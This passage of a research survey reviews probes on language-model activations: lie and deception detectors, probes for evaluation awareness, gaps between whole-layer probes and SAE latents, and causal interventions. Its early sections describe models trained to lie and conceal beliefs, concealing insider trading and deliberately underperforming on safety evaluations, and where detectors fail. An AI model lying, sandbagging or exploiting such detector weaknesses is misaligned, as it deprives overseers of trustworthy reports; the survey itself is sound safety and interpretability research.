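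Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing statements that are obviously true or false and that the model surely knows about. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the true statements in such a set are also widely believed, easy to verify and likely to be in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the test, and researchers can't remove all of these properties without using statements whose truth they are less sure of.

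Researchers label lies by checking what the model says when it has no reason to lie. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question from the model in its usual role as an assistant, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They counted answers that contradicted those correct ones as lies, even when the model was playing a flat-earther. Others might call the flat-earther's answers acting. The definition affects how well a probe seems to transfer, because a probe that follows the character's beliefs fails under the paper's definition but might be right under another.

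In another of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user expects false statements, so true ones count as lies. A probe for literal truth should fail on this dataset.

Models that researchers have trained to lie, known as model organisms, raise a harder problem because they may not actually be lying. A model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it or just repeat a learned response. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. The researchers therefore trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. One of these translated "I went" into French with the feminine "allée" because it believed the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

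This makes the labels more reliable but is somewhat circular. Researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they can detect the lie, so their tests leave out lies that no current method can detect.

### Probes for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers trained a probe on text labelled by the instruction the model received, rather than by what the model believed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The same statement of fact follows either prompt, as if the model had written it, and the probe learns to tell which prompt came before it. Training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

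The training data thus contained no lie that the model had chosen to tell. The probe nevertheless transferred impressively, with AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which, for example, a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. Correcting the cut-off lowered recall to 73.2% but didn't change the AUCs.

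Natarajan and colleagues tried the same prompts with Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The AUC ranged from 0.984, when the prompt openly told the model to lie, to 0.374, when a role put it under pressure to lie about known facts. They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompt, layer, facts and choice of token. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompt explained 71.0%. These percentages depend partly on which options they tried, since they compared only three layers of Gemma.

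They also wrote prompts for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure:

| Probe for Gemma 2 9B | Average AUC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single pair of prompts, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 specific pairs for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 |

A probe trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

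The gain of 0.108 from matched prompts is an upper limit, because the best of 16 probes will look good partly by luck. But two results show that some of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. In new tests they wrote for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases.

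They conclude that the prompts determine which kind of deceptive intent a probe detects. But in one of their examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and the original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting the model's departure from its role rather than deceptive intent.

Lies that models learn in training are harder to detect than lies they tell on instruction. Cooney and colleagues compared the two using balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers that a detector labels correctly:

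| Detector | Prompted lies (balanced accuracy / AUC) | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

Much of the first probe's loss comes from the cut-off, since its AUC of 0.75 is well above chance. Training wasn't the only cause, because the probe was again close to chance when Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to make models hide what they knew about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on trained lies probably comes from training.

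### Probes for being tested

Probes for whether a model is being tested depend on the training prompt too. Noël found that a change of wording can reverse the apparent effect of model size. When Noël divided the variation in the scores of four Qwen2.5 models into its sources, consistent differences between the models accounted for only 0.8%. The ranking of the models changed with the wording, so testing on more texts would hardly improve the comparison. Published studies use one wording, but Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine, even if the models differ as much as published scores imply.

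One published result did better than the others. In a study of 15 models, Noël found that larger models had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.60. Choosing the best layer for each model inflates its score, but correcting for this lowered the correlation only to 0.56. Noël could not repeat the study with other wordings.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a better test, which uses 16 pairs of prompts to find the probe's direction and four separate datasets, including real conversations and mathematics problems, to test it. But in one of the six models, unlike the other five, the probe at the last token was near chance in all but the first few layers, so the paper also reports an average over all tokens. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in format, and a probe could be relying on format cues learned from its training prompts.

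### Which cues can survive transfer?

If a probe trained on one dataset also works on another, that is good evidence that it doesn't rely on a cue found in only one of them. This doesn't show whether the probe relies on a cue that both datasets share, and datasets about honesty share several. A model that lies in an experiment is usually following an instruction to lie or breaking its usual rule of honesty, and its lies usually come after an unusual prompt.

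Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astrologer and a medieval physician. At first, each true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a third test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B included:

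| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

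All five probes seem to transfer well with separate prompts, but two of the four earlier probes fall below chance when the prompt is the same. On the formatting test, all four of those earlier probes score the wrong answer as more truthful than the right one, which suggests that they partly track whether the model is following instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added examples in which the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt means answering falsely. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they designed the training data for that. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is stronger evidence because the training data contained no characters. There are probably other cues that nobody has identified. With Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar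 tests, but its AUC on role-play with the same prompt was 0.171.

Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies with identical wording, so the wording could not help tell them apart. In one dataset, Llama-3.3-70B often replied "I do not know the answer", which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. Across the whole dataset, flagging every denial of knowledge as a lie gives an AUC of 0.916, and a direction based on the difference between deceptive and honest characters reached 0.912. On the identical replies, that direction reached an AUC of only 0.721, while random directions reached up to 0.733.

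They then built a direction for knowledge itself. They put the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the average activations. On the identical replies, this direction had an AUC of 0.793. It also beat the random directions clearly with Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly with Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not with Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. The wording of the replies can't explain these results, but the questions might, because the ones the model lied about may differ in subject or difficulty from the ones it answered honestly.

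## What follows if a whole-layer probe succeeds and no single unit does?

The truth and deception probes in the previous section could use every coordinate of a layer. A single unit would be easier to inspect, because people can read the texts that activate it, but sometimes no unit comes close to matching the probe. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a model trained on data from neutrino detectors. It reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no SAE latent passed the paper's tests for that task.

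A gap like this shows that some weighted sum of the layer's coordinates predicts the labels better than any unit the researcher scored. It doesn't show how the model represents the concept, because at least six explanations are possible:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Superposition: several units share the concept, and each also responds to unrelated things | A sum of a few units separates the texts, and each unit's other activations have nothing in common |
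| Combination: the concept consists of several simpler concepts at once | The units are active together on positives, and each tracks a simpler concept well |
| Union: the concept covers several narrower ones | Each positive activates only one of the units |
| Absorption: a latent tracks the concept, but is inactive on certain words | Those words activate more specific latents that point partly along the probe's direction |
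| Missing from the dictionary: the SAE has no latent for the concept | A larger SAE has one, or a probe does worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation |
| No natural concept: the labels follow a human category that the model doesn't use | Neurons and several different SAEs all fail, but units do well when the researcher redraws the category |

### How several units can carry one concept

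A layer with a few thousand neurons doesn't have enough for every common two-word phrase to have its own. But it can store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Its neurons are then polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated properties.

The "social security" neurons from an earlier section are an example. Gurnee and colleagues examined three from the same layer. Each was active on "social security" but could be even more active on unrelated phrases. When they added the three activations together, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Some made-up values show how this can happen:

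| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Unrelated phrase A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each neuron ranks one unrelated phrase above "social security", so its AUC is only 0.67, while the sum has an AUC of 1. Summing works because only one two-word phrase can end at any token. If phrases A and B could both end at the same token, the sum would be 10, and the model could not distinguish them from "social security".

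A probe on three units can also beat every probe on one unit because the concept combines simpler features that each have their own unit. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. They found neurons that track whether a person is alive, whether the person is female, and which sport an athlete plays. A separate neuron for living female soccer players would add little, since the model can combine these three.

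Suppose each of the three neurons outputs 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise, and the negatives are spread evenly over the other seven combinations. The soccer neuron is active on every positive and on three sevenths of the negatives, so its AUC is 0.79, as it is for the other two neurons. The three outputs sum to 3 for living female soccer players and at most 2 for anyone else, so a probe on all three can separate the positives from the negatives perfectly.

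In both examples, a probe on one unit does badly, a probe on three does well, and all three units are active on the positives. But the "social security" neurons also respond to various unrelated phrases, while a neuron for women should respond to women in every profession. A researcher can therefore test each unit on the simpler concept it seems to track.

A combination of narrower units is easier to recognise. For example, an "athlete" probe might draw on separate neurons for basketball, hockey and other sports. Gurnee and colleagues note that only one of these neurons is active for each athlete, so each neuron would detect athletes with high precision but low recall.

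### Splitting and absorption in SAEs

SAEs often produce unions of this kind. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE with about 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the 4 million SAE had two, and the 34 million SAE had eleven. The best single latent could therefore get worse at detecting San Francisco as the SAE grows, even if the SAE describes the model better.

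In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B and looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for words that begin with a lower-case "l" and one for a capital "L". A probe on both latents did much better than a probe on either one alone. Chanin and colleagues count a concept as split when adding a latent to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03.

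This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together. Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome pattern, which they call feature absorption. One latent seemed to track words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the linear probe classified it correctly. A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component along the probe's direction for S. The "short" latent was about five times as active on this word as the S latent was on others, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent did on those words.

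Absorption follows from the training penalty that keeps most latents at zero, which in many SAEs grows with the latents' total activity. Let the direction for "starts with S" be (1, 0) and the direction for the word "short" be (0, 1), so that "sun" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). An SAE with two latents could reconstruct both words perfectly in either of these ways:

| | Directions of the two latents | Values on "sun" | Values on "short" | Total activity on "short" |
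|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours absorption because it gives a lower total, even though the first latent then misses "short". A whole-layer probe with the weights (1, 0) classifies both words correctly.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature was inactive whenever the more specific feature was present.

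Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested on a language model, and it was more common in SAEs that were larger or had fewer active latents per token. No SAE's latents matched the linear probes. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over.

Adding latents to a probe helps less with absorption than with splitting. Two latents cover both forms of L, but if 50 common words each have a latent that absorbs the S direction, a probe needs all 50 latents to recover those words. The top-activating documents for the main S latent wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they show only words on which that latent is active.

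### When the dictionary has no latent for the concept

An SAE may also have no latent for something the model can reliably recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE needs roughly a billion working latents to have one for that concept alone.

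An SAE can keep the information about a concept without having a single latent for it. As Templeton and colleagues point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A probe on all the latents can test for this. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports this test on a model that predicts protein structure. For one common structure, the strand, a probe on the original activations had an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. But across the structures tested in that part of the model, a probe on all the latents reached about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information and spread it over many latents. In a later part of the model, the probe on all the latents reached only about 82%.

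Researchers can also set the most useful latents to zero and see whether a probe still works. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) reports this test for relations between words in Llama 3.1 8B, with at most 1% of an SAE's latents set to zero. This easily removed the probe's evidence that a second word was more specific than the first, as in "dog" and "beagle". Evidence that the second word was more general, as in "dog" and "animal", was hard to remove, which suggests that many other latents also carry it.

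### Do probes on SAE latents beat ordinary probes?

If SAE latents correspond to concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few relevant latents should have fewer chances to pick up accidental cues. It might then beat an ordinary whole-layer probe when data are scarce or the test texts differ from the training texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improves results. For each of their 113 datasets, they selected the method with the highest AUC on validation data, first from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and then from those five plus probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents. With the larger set, they selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the test results were slightly worse on average.

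Access to SAE probes still brought no average gain when the task was made harder by using as few as two training examples or making one class rare. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse.

One apparent advantage of SAE probes depended on a weak comparison. They beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text, but the ordinary probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

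In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same idea on a safety problem. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They tested the probes on new prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and requests that only look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

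The whole-layer probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the whole-layer probe in some cases.

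Part of the gap came from information the SAEs had lost. On familiar prompts, a whole-layer probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. On the new prompts, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra training.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. Through a latent for question marks, they had found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without that discovery, the whole-layer probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new prompts.

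### Nanda and Marks on what the gap shows

Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, and Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed about these results in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments on the team's post. Nanda wouldn't have been very concerned if SAEs had done slightly worse than probes, but he thought a large gap means they failed to find the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or the SAEs are bad at finding it. He counts the result against SAEs either way, because a useful tool should help with tasks people care about. He also said he had become more pessimistic about SAEs for several reasons, including absorption and failures on other tasks.

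Marks replied that even a perfect SAE, with an understandable latent for everything in the activations, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a separate question from whether SAEs find those concepts. A perfect SAE would also have latents for accidental cues such as question marks, and training a sparse probe does nothing to stop it from using them.

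Kantamneni, Nanda and colleagues had made a similar point about their own study, acknowledging that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

Marks gives a good reason not to expect sparse probes to beat ordinary probes, but that doesn't explain why they did much worse. Even a perfect SAE could produce a gap if harmful intent is a human category that covers malware, poisons, fraud and much else. But the probe also scored lower on the SAE reconstruction, which wouldn't happen with a perfect SAE because its reconstruction would lose nothing. Flaws in the SAEs were therefore at least partly responsible, though this doesn't show how much of the gap for single latents they caused.

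Experiments on artificial data show that SAEs can cause a gap between whole-layer and single-unit probes even when every concept has its own direction. *SynthSAEBench* builds activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. SAEs still gave poor probing results, as they do on language models, and none of the five types tested recovered the features perfectly. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so most features couldn't have their own, which is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

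Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-workers had done this with a classifier that predicted people's occupations from biographies, removing latents for gender without any data labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

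### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that the disappointing results for SAEs all come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. A researcher with labels for harmful intent can train a probe and has little need for an SAE. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts matter, because an SAE provides a list of candidates.

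For example, researchers looked for features of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines to find candidates, then used a language model to describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

Errors in a latent also do less harm in this kind of work. A latent for protests that misses half the relevant headlines is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protests matter. The researcher can then label the headlines properly and check whether they do.

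Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to the SAE's reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. This can't be the full explanation, because a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from, as an earlier section showed. Researchers hoped SAE probes would benefit in this way, by discarding accidental cues and keeping the concept.

Ordinary probes, like SAEs, can reveal unexpected concepts; for example, one picked up the punctuation cue in the ChatGPT dataset. But a probe finds one direction per dataset, while an SAE can suggest many separate cues. Smith and colleagues kept using SAEs to debug datasets, though they made research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

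### Are SAE latents better units than neurons?

All of this assumes that training an SAE provides something the model's neurons don't. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their latents merely reproduced the neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet. In a random sample, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. They also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use the descriptions to predict activations on new text. The predictions were considerably better for the latents, and the neurons they inspected by hand typically responded to several unrelated things.

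A good score for the best latent is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which some core parts stay at their random starting values. The best single latent was about equally accurate in both. The paper's explanation is that, among tens of thousands of latents, some match a concept by chance.

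In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues challenge the belief that neurons are too entangled to be useful. They tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are", by keeping a small set of units and replacing all the others with their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's choice almost completely, similar to the number of SAE latents required.

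Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the output of each MLP, where the neurons' values have already been mixed together. Sets of those output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves and a better method for estimating which ones matter.

These results are compatible with those of Templeton and colleagues, because a task can depend on only 200 neurons even if most of them are hard to describe. Arora and colleagues studied how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

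A researcher who finds a gap should therefore score both neurons and the latents of more than one SAE. If a neuron tracks the concept and no latent does, the problem lies with the SAEs. If no unit of either kind tracks it, the model may still use the probe's direction as a whole, because it need not store a concept along a single neuron or latent.

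## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A unit or a whole-layer probe can track a concept perfectly even if the rest of the model doesn't use that information. To test whether later layers use it, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how the output changes.

### Four ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention is to hold a unit at zero, a form of ablation. This can give the unit a value it never normally has. If a unit is usually at 5 and rises to 6 on French text, setting it to 0 may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to French. Holding the unit at its average value is often safer.

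A probe's direction usually involves many coordinates, so researchers remove the part of the activation that lies along it. If u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, they compute

h′ = h − (h·u) u

For example, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the component of h along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose component along u is zero.

The original probe now gives every text the same score, but a new probe may still find the concept. If two coordinates record whether a text is French and the original probe used only one, the other is still intact. Researchers can therefore train another probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. A method called LEACE needs only a single calculation to erase everything a linear probe could use.

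Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and save the activation at "France" in layer 5. She then runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", replaces the activation at "Italy" in layer 5 with the saved one, and runs the later layers. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activation was enough to cause the change.

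Steering adds a direction v to the activation, with a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + αv

| Intervention | Result if the model uses the information | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a unit at zero or its average | The output no longer reflects the concept | Necessity |
| Remove a direction | The output no longer reflects the concept | Necessity |
| Copy an activation from an input without the concept into a run with it | The output no longer reflects the concept | Necessity |
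| Copy an activation from an input with the concept into a run without it | The output now reflects the concept | Sufficiency |
| Add a direction | The output now reflects the concept | Sufficiency |

Sufficiency here means that the change is enough while the rest of the model works normally.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model's performance depends on a concept. The method finds the concept's direction with a linear probe, removes it, and measures how much performance changes, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy asked in a paper's title whether probing accuracy entails relevance to the model's task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites both 2021 papers to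 argue that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, so accuracy can't show which direction the model uses, if any.

### Why removing a French neuron can do so little

When Gurnee and colleagues held a French neuron at zero, the error on French text rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. This is roughly what one would expect if the larger model used many neurons for what the smaller model does with one, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

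Redundancy can hide a unit's role completely. Suppose two neurons both output 1 on French text, and later layers treat a text as French if their sum is at least 1. Setting either neuron alone to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero stops later layers from treating the text as French. The model uses both neurons even though either one would be enough.

A researcher could test this explanation by setting several French neurons to zero at once and comparing the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports a similar test on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step. Removing any single head did not change Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on questions about dates, but removing ten together lowered it by 17.2 percentage points.

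The effect may also be small because the model seldom needs the neuron. Most French words are recognisable as French on their own, but "pain" could be English or the French word for bread. If removing the neuron raises the error by 20% on only one token in 100, the average error rises by only 0.2%. Measuring the error separately on ambiguous words would show the larger effect.

### A nearly perfect probe for dates

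Fadnavis and colleagues asked language models questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. They trained linear probes to predict the day of the year from the activations. The probes predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position on a circle, so that December 31st and January 1st would be close together. A probe on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B explained 98.1% of the variance, and one on layer 20 explained 99.6%.

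They then removed the probe's two directions from layer 1. The model's accuracy on the questions fell by only 0.6 points, from 42%. LEACE had no effect either.

For comparison, they searched the same layer for directions that the model needed to predict the right answer. They started with four directions, measured how well the model predicted the answer with those directions removed, and adjusted them to make the predictions worse. After 400 rounds, removing the four directions reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. Removing four random directions reduced it by an average of 0.04 points.

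Fadnavis and colleagues call the angle between the probe's directions and those found by the search the readout–mediator angle. It was 88°, which sounds like strong evidence that the two are unrelated. But in a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. For two random planes in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the typical angle is

arccos √(2/2304) ≈ 88.3°

The angle shows only that the probe's direction was no closer to the damaging directions than a randomly chosen direction. Even a direction at right angles to them could affect the answer in some other way, so the removal test is more important evidence.

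A probe can miss the directions a model uses because it is trained to find the directions that best predict the label. Suppose one coordinate records the date exactly, another records it with some noise, and later layers use only the noisy one. The probe will put all its weight on the exact coordinate, and removing that coordinate won't affect the model's answer.

The result was similar in three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where removing the four directions found by the search cost 44 to 51 points. It also held for two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B:

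| Task | Change after removing the probe's directions | Change after removing the directions found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Days between dates | −0.6 points | −42 points |
| Positions on a number line | +6 points | −20 points |
| Adding single digits | 0 points | −68 points |

However, the search rewarded any kind of damage, so the directions it found might not carry dates or durations. After their removal, the model's answers no longer began with a number. The model may need these directions to recognise that the question calls for a number, not to calculate it. The SAE latents closest to them in layer 1 responded to forms of the verb "to be", which would fit this explanation. On 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, the average damage was only about a thirteenth as large, so the removal did not simply break the model.

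The evidence is stronger for the first half of the finding, that the model could answer without the directions the probe used in that layer. But it doesn't show that the model could answer without any internal record of the dates. The same information may be available at other tokens, such as the date tokens, and attention can still move it from there.

Two studies suggest that models sometimes use the directions that probes find, although Fadnavis and colleagues describe the mismatch between the two as a general failure of probing. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues found directions that predict numerical properties such as birth years. Changing the activations along these directions changed the models' answers to questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. In *Shape Happens*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied dates.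 In the example they highlight, adding noise along the directions they had found lowered accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise along random directions changed it by about half a percentage point.

Wang and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence. For 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of name, they measured how sensitive a model's prediction error was to small changes along a probe's directions. They compared this with the sensitivity along the directions of a probe trained on arbitrary labels. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the error was more sensitive along the real probe's directions in 90% of measurements across concepts, layers and stages of training after the first few dozen steps. Sensitivity to a small change doesn't prove that the model needs a direction, but these results make it unlikely that probes generally find directions no better than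 random ones.

### Information that the model has but doesn't need

These tests are easier to judge when researchers know what a task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It doesn't need to know the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

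On the harder versions of the task, a probe could predict depth with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true values. Removing the probe's depth directions did not lower the model's accuracy on those versions. Another probe predicted distance, which measures how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure, and removing a few of its directions also had almost no effect.

Sharma and colleagues then blocked attention from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. They also tested sufficiency by copying correct activations into a run on a corrupted sequence. Copying them before the second layer's attention step did not help, but copying them after it restored the right answer every time. The model therefore retrieves the bracket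 it needs during that attention step.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention step, they found that the depth and distance directions helped determine which bracket the model attended to. An ablation with no effect shows only that the model doesn't need the information at that place for that output.

A probe can also fail to read information from activations that do affect the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches and outputs the count from an extra summary token. They took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a second version without B. Then they copied the activation at A from the run on the first image into the run on the second.

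Copying A's activation in the middle layers from one image to the other changed the model's count from one to two, and copying it in the other direction changed the count from two to one. A was present in both images, so its activation evidently contained information about the rest of the image.

| Activation | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
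| Shape, middle layers | Not accurately | Yes |
| Shape, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that the model moves information from the shapes to the summary token in the middle layers. Copying the summary token too early has no effect because later attention steps overwrite it. By the final layers, the shapes contain the count, but the model no longer reads it from them.

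The probe's poor accuracy on shapes in the middle layers doesn't prove that the count was absent, because the probe had only about 750 training images for 768 coordinates and the information may not have been linear. But when images had more shapes, copying the shapes' activations often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it, which supports the view that the information was partial.

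A direction can strongly affect a model even if it separates two classes less accurately than a random direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B. Changing the activation along it had a far larger effect than changing it along any of 100 random directions. But it separated two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so a search that ranked directions by accuracy would have missed it. A probe on the whole layer reached 100%.

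### When the intervention itself misleads

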